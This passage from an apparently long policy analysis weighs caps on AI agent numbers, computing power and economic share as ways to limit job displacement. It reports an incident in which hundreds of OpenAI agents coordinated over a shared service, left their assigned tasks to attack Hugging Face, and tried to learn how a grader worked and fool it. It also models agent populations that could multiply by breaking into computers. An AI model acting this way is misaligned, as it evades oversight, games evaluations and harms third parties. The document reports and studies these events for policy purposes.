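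Single agents have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and in March it corrected an error that had inflated some recent models' results by up to a quarter.

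A longer horizon lets one agent take over jobs that used to need a person to plan and check the steps, which raises the share of its work that replaces people. It does not make the agent faster, so r in the displacement formula does not change. Under a cap on the number of agents, the model with a 60-minute horizon counts the same as the one with a 16-hour horizon.

### One agent with many jobs

One agent can also displace many people by taking many jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates an online freelance marketplace in which all the workers are AI agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The marketplace awards jobs by price and reputation, and good work raises an agent's reputation for that type of job.

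The researchers varied how many jobs one agent could hold at a time. When the limit was high, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share, because they could accept every job they were competitive for. The effect was strongest when all jobs needed the same skill, which allowed a single agent to dominate the market. Work was spread more evenly when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 when one participant gets nearly everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. This part of the study used 100 agents that made their choices at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than clever bidding.

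There were always 100 agents, whether they shared the work or a few of them did most of it, so a regulator counting agents would have seen no difference. In a real market, a cap of 100 agents would protect human freelancers only if it also limited how many jobs each agent could hold. Otherwise, one popular agent could take all the other agents' work and then the freelancers' work too.

The simulation has no human workers, and Chiu and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces a whole labour market. In a second test, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs each round. No agent could win more than three jobs a round, and the most successful took 15 per cent of the market. The limit on simultaneous jobs kept market shares low even though some models were much better bidders than others.

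In the same study, when the marketplace published the winning prices, agents undercut one another round after round and prices kept falling. Human freelancers bidding against them would face those prices however few agents there were.

### Same model, same budget

Supporters of a number cap can reply that these comparisons mostly change something besides the number of agents. If every agent runs the same model with the same computing budget, a firm with more agents should get more done. Zhan and colleagues' results support this. They held the model and the time limit fixed, and the mean score rose at every step from one agent to 128. Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, the group of 128 had passed 30 per cent of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The group of 32 took an hour to reach that level and the group of eight took an hour and a half,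 while the single agent had not reached it after two hours.

The reply is even stronger for ordinary office work. Insurance claims don't depend on one another, so twice as many identical agents settle about twice as many claims, without the coordination problems. Most of the jobs that a cap is meant to protect are probably more like settling claims than solving the Navier–Stokes problem. If two insurers use the same model in the same way, the one with 600 agents probably replaces twice as many people as the one with 300.

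But a law would have to keep those conditions in place. Crawley and Tanaka, whose theory is about how large a group of agents must be before it can grow by itself, count an agent as a unit only after fixing its model, tools and computing budget. A cap would need a definition at least as strict, and the definition would need updating with every new model. Models can change even within a short run, as when OpenAI switched models during one that lasted less than four days.

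A firm can change its agents' computing budget even more easily than their model, since letting each agent think longer doesn't visibly change the number of agents. An inspector would have to measure how much computing power every agent uses. Those measurements add up to the firm's total, and a government that could measure the total could limit it directly.

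## The attack on Hugging Face: when the number of agents is itself the danger

The number of agents is a flawed guide to displacement because firms can get the same work out of fewer of them. It may be a better guide to the risk that a large group of agents will cooperate in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that was supposed to keep the agents apart from one another.

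### A message board nobody planned

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent has to break into a test program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and closed-off environment.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help in a software service that all the agents used. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood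 Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI.

The attack began early on 11 July, after one agent found a first weakness and another confirmed it. Within hours, hundreds of agents had stopped their other work to take part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined. Many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them.

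### Why strangers helped one another

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its code this way. They spent much of their effort learning how the grader worked and how to fool it.

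METR thinks this was also the main reason for the attack, because the agents hoped to find clues about the grader on Hugging Face's servers. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 were mainly after the grader, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. METR's staff had no time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks.

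If METR is right, that helps explain why so many agents cooperated. An agent gains little from the answer to another agent's task, but a trick that fooled the grader would have helped them all. OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, so they could have passed by handing in the codes they had already calculated.

### Whether the number mattered

METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. One project needed at least two agents because the grader ran only after an agent had handed in its work and shut down, so no agent could watch its own grading. But an agent near the end of its run could set up an automatic report to the board, where agents still running could read it. At least one such report revealed part of how the grader worked.

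A large group could also lose members and still carry on. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. One agent acted as a manager and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it.

But METR warns that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the grader they imagined. A much smaller group had already found a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Between 53 and 76 agents were posting on the board at that time.

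METR could not test smaller groups under the same conditions, because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model that powered about 95 per cent of the attackers. So nobody knows whether 100 agents would have attacked Hugging Face, or how far they would have got.

Factors other than the number of agents also mattered. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board and the attack if they had harder tasks and used more reasoning. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, giving agents the instructions and software that its coding customers get reduced their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but even a much smaller effect would lower the danger without cutting the number of agents.

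Suppose OpenAI launched 24,000 agents, which would mean one in 20 found the board. With a cap of 1,000 agents and the same proportion, the board would have had 50 members, about as many as it had after three hours. The cap might have prevented the attack, but probably not the cheating.

A cap on group size would have had no effect, because officially every agent was working alone. OpenAI could truthfully have reported tens of thousands of single-agent groups. This danger depends on how many agents can reach one another, whether or not anyone intended them to.

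### When a group can grow by itself

OpenAI had launched all the agents that met on the board. Crawley and Tanaka, whose October 2026 paper supplied the group-success curves in the previous section, consider what would happen if agents could launch more agents themselves. Agents that break into computers could use them to run more agents, which could then break into more computers.

The theory uses an idea from ecology. In 1932 Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species this effect is so strong that a small population dies out while a larger one in the same place grows. The population threshold is the size that separates the two outcomes.

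Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit, which they define as an active AI system that can help to add further units. A copied model that nobody has started does not count, nor does a hijacked computer with no working agent on it. A controlling agent and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system. This definition is narrower than most that a regulator might choose, and it excludes nearly every agent now working in an office. An agent that the group recruits counts, so the message board's population grew by this definition even though OpenAI had started every agent on it.

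Time passes in rounds, and in each round the whole group makes one joint attempt to add units. The average change in the population is

change in N = κ × p(N) × N − μ × N

N is the number of units, and p(N) is the chance that a group of that size succeeds. If it does, it adds κ new units for each existing one. The last term accounts for the fraction μ of units that disappear each round because they run out of computing budget, lose their access or get shut down.

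The population grows if κ × p(N) is larger than μ. Gains match losses at a success rate of p<sub>crit</sub> = μ/κ. If success doubles the group (κ = 1) and a fifth of the units disappear each round (μ = 0.2), the group must succeed more than 20 per cent of the time to grow.

If the units worked separately, each one's chance of success would not depend on how many others there were. Doubling the population would double both gains and losses, so a cap would not affect whether the population grew or shrank. If the units cooperate, each one's chance of success, p(N), rises with the population size N, and a large enough group can pass the critical rate even though no single agent has improved.

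Setting the success curve equal to p<sub>crit</sub> and solving for the size of the group gives the threshold:

N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> × ((1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>crit</sub>))<sup>1/β</sup>

- N<sub>ref</sub> is the size of a group that someone has tested.
- p<sub>ref</sub> is that group's success rate.
- p<sub>crit</sub> is the success rate at which gains match losses.
- β is the gain from cooperating, as in the previous section's curves.

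### From 463 agents to 90

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10 per cent of the time. The critical rate is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. The fraction in the formula is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents.

The laboratory would see its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, larger groups of the same agents would do as follows:

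| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per round | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 15.6 | 20 |
| 463 | 20% | 93 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 221 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 2,816 | 2,000 |

A legislator who trusted these figures might cap such groups at 400. A group of that size would gain an average of 78 agents a round and lose 80, so it would slowly shrink.

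Then the developer releases a better model, and 16 of the new agents succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 10. The fraction becomes 0.85/0.80, or 1.0625, and the threshold falls to about 90. A group of 400 would now gain 96 agents a round and still lose 80. Every firm is obeying the same cap as before, but the group can grow. If the next model raised the success rate to 20 per cent, even the 16 agents in the laboratory would be at the threshold.

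Defenders can push the threshold up by shutting agents down faster. If they remove a quarter of the agents each round instead of a fifth, the critical rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent:

| Success rate of 16 agents | Threshold if a fifth disappear each round | Threshold if a quarter disappear each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 463 | about 2,930 |
| 15% | 90 | about 570 |

This modest improvement in defence more than makes up for the better model. If defenders removed agents faster than even a successful group could add them (μ > κ), no group would grow. OpenAI's plans after the attack mostly aim to strengthen defence. It promises tighter isolation, wider monitoring, more safety training and a faster response to incidents. It believes its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

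### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing instead of a fixed cap. A developer starts with a small group of agents in a controlled environment and gradually adds more, measuring at each step how much better the group gets at the dangerous tasks. The developer uses these measurements to estimate the threshold, keeps the groups it deploys below it, and repeats the process with each new generation of models.

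A permanent quota usually applies to everyone and stays the same until legislators change it, whereas a paced limit applies to one model with particular tools and a particular computing budget. In the example, the developer would have to cut its limit from below 463 agents to below 90 when the new model arrived, and could raise it again if its defences improved. Crawley and Tanaka present pacing the number of agents as a second measure alongside the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to pace the capability of models.

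The tests would be expensive and risky. To find out how well 500 agents attack computers together, developers have to let 500 agents try. ExploitGym tested these skills in an environment that OpenAI thought was closed. Developers would also struggle to know how many agents they were testing if others could find a way to join, as they did in July. They would need proof that their test environment could contain the agents before they first increased the number.

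If Parliament or Congress wanted to make pacing compulsory, it could require each developer to publish its measurements and have an outside body check the estimate. Otherwise, developers would be setting limits on their own products. Crawley and Tanaka ask laboratories to make their results available for oversight but do not say who should provide that oversight.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

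Crawley and Tanaka invented the figures in their example and say that the theory does not make precise predictions. The theory doesn't show that any existing group of agents is near a threshold. The only published cyber results they could find for different group sizes are the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, which stop at 16 agents, far fewer than the 10,000 in the Navier–Stokes run. Those tests measure skill at exploiting known flaws, which is only part of what agents would have to do to increase their number.

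Small changes in β cause large changes in the threshold. With everything else in the example unchanged, the threshold is about 1,780 agents at the lowest value fitted to those results (0.025) and about 88 at the highest (0.069). An official using this to set a legal cap could defend almost any number in that range.

The threshold also depends on the shape of the curve. In the example, it rises from 463 to 1,714 if extra agents partly duplicate one another's work, and to about 550 if they share a bottleneck. With a bottleneck, no group can grow if β is below roughly 0.026. If large groups get in one another's way and cannot split up, only groups of 761 to 2,610 agents grow. A group of 3,000 would then shrink, but a cap that cut it to 2,000 would let it grow.

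The model assumes that the same fraction of agents disappears every round, whatever the size of the group, but the July incident suggests otherwise. A few days before the attack, the agents' activity had overloaded the service they shared, and the outage set off an investigation. A larger group may be easier to notice. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All 11 of the agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then or soon after, and the attack faded. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The model treats all agents as interchangeable, so it cannot show how losing its coordinators affects a group.

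It also assumes that computing power and other resources never run short. Real agents would eventually run out of computers they could break into, and the gains per round would fall. This would limit the population's size, but a limit in the millions would be little comfort.

Finally, the formula uses averages. With the figures used here, a group of 400 succeeds in about one round in five, and a single success would take it from 400 to 720, past the threshold of 463. A cap would therefore need to be set well below the estimated threshold.

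### Loss of control and loss of work

The attack on Hugging Face was a failure to control agents. It replaced no paid work, so f in the displacement formula was zero. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. The warning is relevant to displacement only where it concerns people's power to decide. For several days, hundreds of agents made decisions that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and the company did not connect the agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

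Even there, the attack only partly resembles the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their account, people hand over decisions on purpose, whereas in July the agents did what OpenAI had tried to prevent. Better isolation would have helped OpenAI, but it would not help a loan officer whose bank has chosen to give loan decisions to an agent.

A population of agents that grew out of control could take over computers that hospitals, banks and governments rely on, and people could then lose far more than jobs. But a legal cap would restrain such a population only before it started to grow, since agents that multiply without permission would not appear in any official count.

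A cap meant to prevent such an attack would also be very different from one meant to protect jobs. It would limit how many capable agents could reach one another, perhaps to a few hundred, but not the number of separate groups. A country could have 2,000 isolated groups of 400 agents, and those 800,000 agents, working around the clock at human speed, could displace up to 3.4 million full-time workers. But a national cap of 800,000 agents would let one laboratory run tens of thousands of them together, as OpenAI did in July.

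## Limits on computing power: a draft treaty, a speed limit and a data-centre moratorium

Every AI agent runs on chips, so a government could limit the chips instead of counting agents. Three recent proposals would do this in different ways. A draft treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. An essay adds a limit on how fast a trained model may run, and a bill in the US Senate would halt construction of new data centres. Only the Senate bill makes protecting jobs one of its main aims.

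### From chips to worker-equivalents

A developer uses computing power once to train a model and again every time an agent works. Displacement depends mainly on the second use. An estimate of how much human work a stock of chips could do starts with the number of chips multiplied by the arithmetic operations each one performs in a day. Dividing that by the operations the model needs to produce one token gives tokens per day, and dividing again by the tokens an agent needs for one person's daily work gives worker-equivalents.

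Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this calculation for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others. Epoch assumed the chips reached only 5 to 30 per cent of their full speed, which gave about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Epoch combined the token count implied by these figures with a second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, to get about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 40 million per H100.

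Epoch tried two methods for the last step, which was the least certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work.

| Tokens needed for one person's daily work | Workers per chip | Workers across 480,000 chips |
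|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 165 | 79 million |
| 800,000 (software tasks, low) | 49 | 24 million |
| 8 million (software tasks, high) | 5 | 2.4 million |

Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It applied only to tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch did not conclude that 7 million people would soon lose their jobs. In the displacement formula, the estimate covers N × h × r but not f, the fraction of the output that replaces human work.

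Token counts can also mislead, because agents often reread stored text. In August 2026, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. But more than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from stored text they were rereading, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Without that text, the agents used at most about 1.1 trillion tokens.

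Epoch has since made a larger estimate by a different method. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

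These figures cover all the world's chips, so comparing them with the 7 million for OpenAI does not show a growth rate. They are based on hours, with no adjustment for how fast or how well the agents work, and on all the chips running agents. If only a fifth did, the range for the most capable models would be 28 to 140 million employees.

### A treaty that limits training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at everything until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

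The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would cover some models well below the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

To enforce this, the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week and the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about two years.

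Governments would first have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do some of this work.

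Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, and that world leaders might want a solution to unemployment before lifting it. But the treaty would let companies keep running their existing models on as many chips as they like, inside monitored facilities. It would therefore limit how capable future agents become, but not how much work present ones take over. If it came into force now, the insurer that uses agents to settle claims could keep all of them, and its competitors could buy the same system. They chose to limit training partly because controls on running models would be more intrusive.

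### A speed limit for one model

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes ceilings on running models as well as training them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, lists his limits as 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it. Above lower thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>, developers would need a licence or monitoring. Of the other seven proposals, only Miotti's has a speed limit, which is stricter at 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

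A speed limit restricts r, which a cap on the number of agents does not. Together, the two limits would set a maximum on displacement. For example, a firm allowed 100 agents at no more than 20 times human speed could displace at most 8,400 people, however good its software became. A speed limit alone would set no maximum, because the firm could run more agents.

The AI 2027 scenario shows how much speed matters. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast is now dated, but the arithmetic still applies. A cap of one million agents would allow all of these copies. Also limiting them to human speed would cut their total output by 98 per cent.

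Aguirre's ceiling of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second is far too high to hold an agent like GPT-5 to 20 times human speed. On Epoch's figures for GPT-5, that much computing power would produce between 170 million and 1 billion tokens a second, while human thinking runs at about eight. The ceiling would have to be between one and six million times lower. Aguirre set his limits to prevent superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he expects that with the ceilings in place AI agents would replace far fewer jobs outright, but that "huge labor displacement is still probable" over several years. He therefore also proposes a universal basic income, or a basic share of assets, and more reward for work that is hard to automate.

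A much lower ceiling would raise the problem of what counts as one agent. A firm that wanted an agent 200 times as fast as a person could instead split the work among ten agents, each running at 20 times human speed. It would lose little efficiency on insurance claims, which are easy to divide, and more on tasks where agents get in one another's way. A ceiling in operations per second would also allow faster agents whenever engineers found a way to produce a token with fewer operations.

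### A halt to new data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres in December 2025, days after more than 230 progressive groups asked Congress for one, according to Mother Jones (2026). On 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly ends the moratorium.

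Displacement is central to the bill. Its findings quote Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and cite a reported plan by Amazon to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. One condition for ending the moratorium is that the economic gains of AI benefit workers, including through "policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence". Other conditions are that the federal government approves AI products before release, that there is a way to share AI companies' wealth with the public, and that new data centres do not raise people's electricity bills.

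The bill does not define what counts as preventing job displacement. If it means that nobody may lose a job to AI, no law could satisfy it. But whichever laws Congress passed, it would also have to vote to end the moratorium, and a Congress with the votes to do that could also repeal the condition. The moratorium would mainly put pressure on lawmakers to agree on legislation.

The bill would also produce very little information about displacement. It would require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each data centre's water, energy, noise and finances, and on the jobs the centre created, but it would not require anyone to count the jobs lost to the agents running there.

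The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. In January 2026 the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, a 20-megawatt site would hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 2,000 times as many as the draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. Based on Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, those chips could do the work of about 440,000 people.

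Freezing construction would have a large effect because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a rate that would increase it elevenfold in two years. A moratorium in one country would not stop all of this growth, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. To limit building elsewhere, the bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

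When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (AP, carried by PBS, 2026), and it does not appear to have become law. Smaller moratoria have had more success. Mother Jones reported in March that dozens of cities and counties had introduced them and that legislators in at least a dozen states, including New York, Georgia and Wyoming, had proposed statewide ones. Most of these responded to local objections to data centres, so they would slow the growth in AI agents only as a side effect.

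### Many weak agents and one strong one

Computing power is in one way a better proxy for displacement risk than the number of agents, because every agent uses it and stronger agents generally use more. When the insurer's engineers cut 600 instances to 75, the chips still processed the same number of claims, so a limit on computing power would have constrained the system even though the cap on agents did not.

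Chips are also easier to inspect than agents. They are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity. Five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An inspector can check a data centre without deciding where one agent ends and the next begins. But a limit on OpenAI and its closest competitors alone would miss most of the chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

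Computing power is a weaker proxy for displacement when firms use different models. Li and Bye's figures imply that a given stock of chips could supply 11 to 57 times as many working hours with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the most capable models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is good enough to settle insurance claims, a limit on computing power would allow far more displacement of claims handlers than of people whose jobs need the best models. Performance on hard problems also rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so halving a firm's chips may lower its performance on those problems by only a few points, but it would halve the number of claims the firm could settle.

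### What a fixed ceiling allows after two years

A fixed ceiling loosens as AI improves, at a rate that depends on whether it limits training or running.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would allow a model that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train today. DeepSeek-R1 would then need about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so anyone with approval could legally train its equal. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to fewer than two to give the same protection. The factor of three is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

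For running AI models, the closest measure is the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch found in September 2026 that this price had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. If the same trend held for office work, a fixed budget would buy 169 times as much of it after two years, and chips that could replace 1,000 clerks could then replace 169,000.

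That figure probably overstates how fast a ceiling on computing power would loosen, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, neither of which reduces the operations an agent needs. If cheaper chips accounted for a factor of two each year, the remaining factor of 6.5 would still allow 42 times as much work after two years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of a given level of performance was falling remarkably fast, but they warn that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Replacing a clerk takes a roughly fixed level of ability, so a ceiling would loosen quickly for clerical work and more slowly for jobs that only the newest and most expensive models can do.

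The effect of a cap on computing power also depends on the unit it uses. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a common way of comparing chips, grew only 2.6 times. A ceiling on peak speed would therefore have let firms run nearly 1.8 times as many agents after one year. Agents need a lot of fast memory as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have more of it. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same findings, says that one Nvidia GB300 chip can run eight times as many agents as an H200, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. These figures are modelled, and when Epoch tested one model, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted output.

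| Ceiling, held fixed | Yearly gain | What it allows after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 3 times | Models that would take 9 times as many operations today |
| Peak speed of all chips | 1.8 times, if last year's gain repeats | 3.1 times as many agents |
| Money spent on running agents | 13 times | 169 times as much work of a fixed quality |

The rows overlap because better chips are part of the reason prices fall, so their gains should not be multiplied together. The second row may also overstate future gains, since Epoch expects growth to slow and its model gives the GB300's successor only about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity.

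### Ceilings that tighten on a schedule

Lawmakers could lower a ceiling every year by the expected gain. The draft treaty lets its members change the thresholds. If they cut the training limit by a factor of three each year, it would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years and about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five. The five-year figure is less than half the level below which the treaty now requires no approval. Regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments should not monitor those even if they could.

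Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the gain itself by banning research that makes general AI models more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so inspectors could interview them and check what they are working on. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restricting it to protect jobs would be even harder to justify, because the research that lets an AI system replace a clerk using fewer chips also makes every other use of AI cheaper.

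A schedule for running agents would have to be much steeper. If the price trend were a fair guide, the number of chips allowed would have to fall by more than 92 per cent a year to hold displacement steady. It would drop from January's 15 million H100-equivalents to about 89,000 in two years, and owners would have to switch off the rest. If it fell by a factor of three a year instead, about 1.7 million could stay on after two years. A government that picked the wrong rate would either let displacement grow several times over or shut down most of the industry unnecessarily. It would do better to test every year how much clerical work a fixed number of chips can do and set the next ceiling from the result.

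The Senate bill addresses part of the problem by banning upgrades, but it does not define "upgrade". Replacing H200s with GB300s would surely count, while replacing a broken server might not. Installing a more efficient model on the same chips would probably be legal, because the bill defines a data centre by its buildings and equipment.

### Medical research and clerks on the same chips

A ceiling on computing power limits AI that searches for drugs as well as AI that replaces payroll clerks. The treaty's inspectors and proposed on-chip devices would not distinguish between these uses, because they would check whether a chip is training or running a model, but not what the model is for.

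If a ceiling makes chips scarce, they will go to the buyers who pay most. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 did an hour's software work for 1 to 10 dollars, against 50 to 100 dollars for an engineer. If scarcity raised GPT-5's cost tenfold, replacing an engineer would still save money in many cases, but replacing a clerk on 20 dollars an hour would do so only near the cheap end of the range. The ceiling would therefore protect low-paid workers best. It would also leave a medical laboratory on a fixed grant with a tenth as much computing, even if its research displaced nobody. Companies that already owned data centres could charge more for them, so a moratorium might enrich the technology companies criticised in the Senate bill.

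Aguirre answers that much of the benefit does not require the largest models. Narrow systems that predict or model one thing fit well within his ceilings, and he would give them to existing biologists and chemists. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Scher and colleagues would likewise make exceptions for AI built for a specific, safe application. One of their examples is self-driving cars, which are safe in the sense that they will not become superintelligent, but which Washington's councillors kept out partly to protect drivers.

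A government could reserve some computing power for hospitals and universities and apply the ceiling to everyone else. Firms would then call as much of their work research as they could. Officials would have to find out what each agent does and whose work it replaces, which counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary.

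## Limits on economic share: the bank deposit cap and labour's share of income

Lawmakers could limit AI's share of the economy instead of capping agents or chips. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) compared 32 AI governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that sets a numerical limit on displacement across the economy. American banking law, however, has included a limit on economic share since 1994.

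### Ten per cent of the nation's deposits

In 1994 Congress let banks merge across state lines with few restrictions. *JPMorgan clears the First Republic wreckage* (Tully, 2023) reports that Congress attached a cap to calm fears that the biggest banks would become even more powerful. Under the U.S. Code, regulators may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10 per cent of all deposits in insured American banks and savings institutions. A separate limit, usually 30 per cent, applies within a state where both banks already have branches.

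The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2007) shows how regulators calculate a bank's share of national deposits. Bank of America wanted to buy LaSalle, a Chicago bank. The Federal Reserve added up the deposits that every insured institution reports each quarter under a definition in federal law, leaving out deposits held abroad. The total was 6,828 billion dollars. Bank of America had 615.4 billion and LaSalle's parent company 59.1 billion, so the merger would raise Bank of America's share from 9.01 to 9.88 per cent. That would leave it about 8 billion dollars below the cap, and the Federal Reserve approved the purchase.

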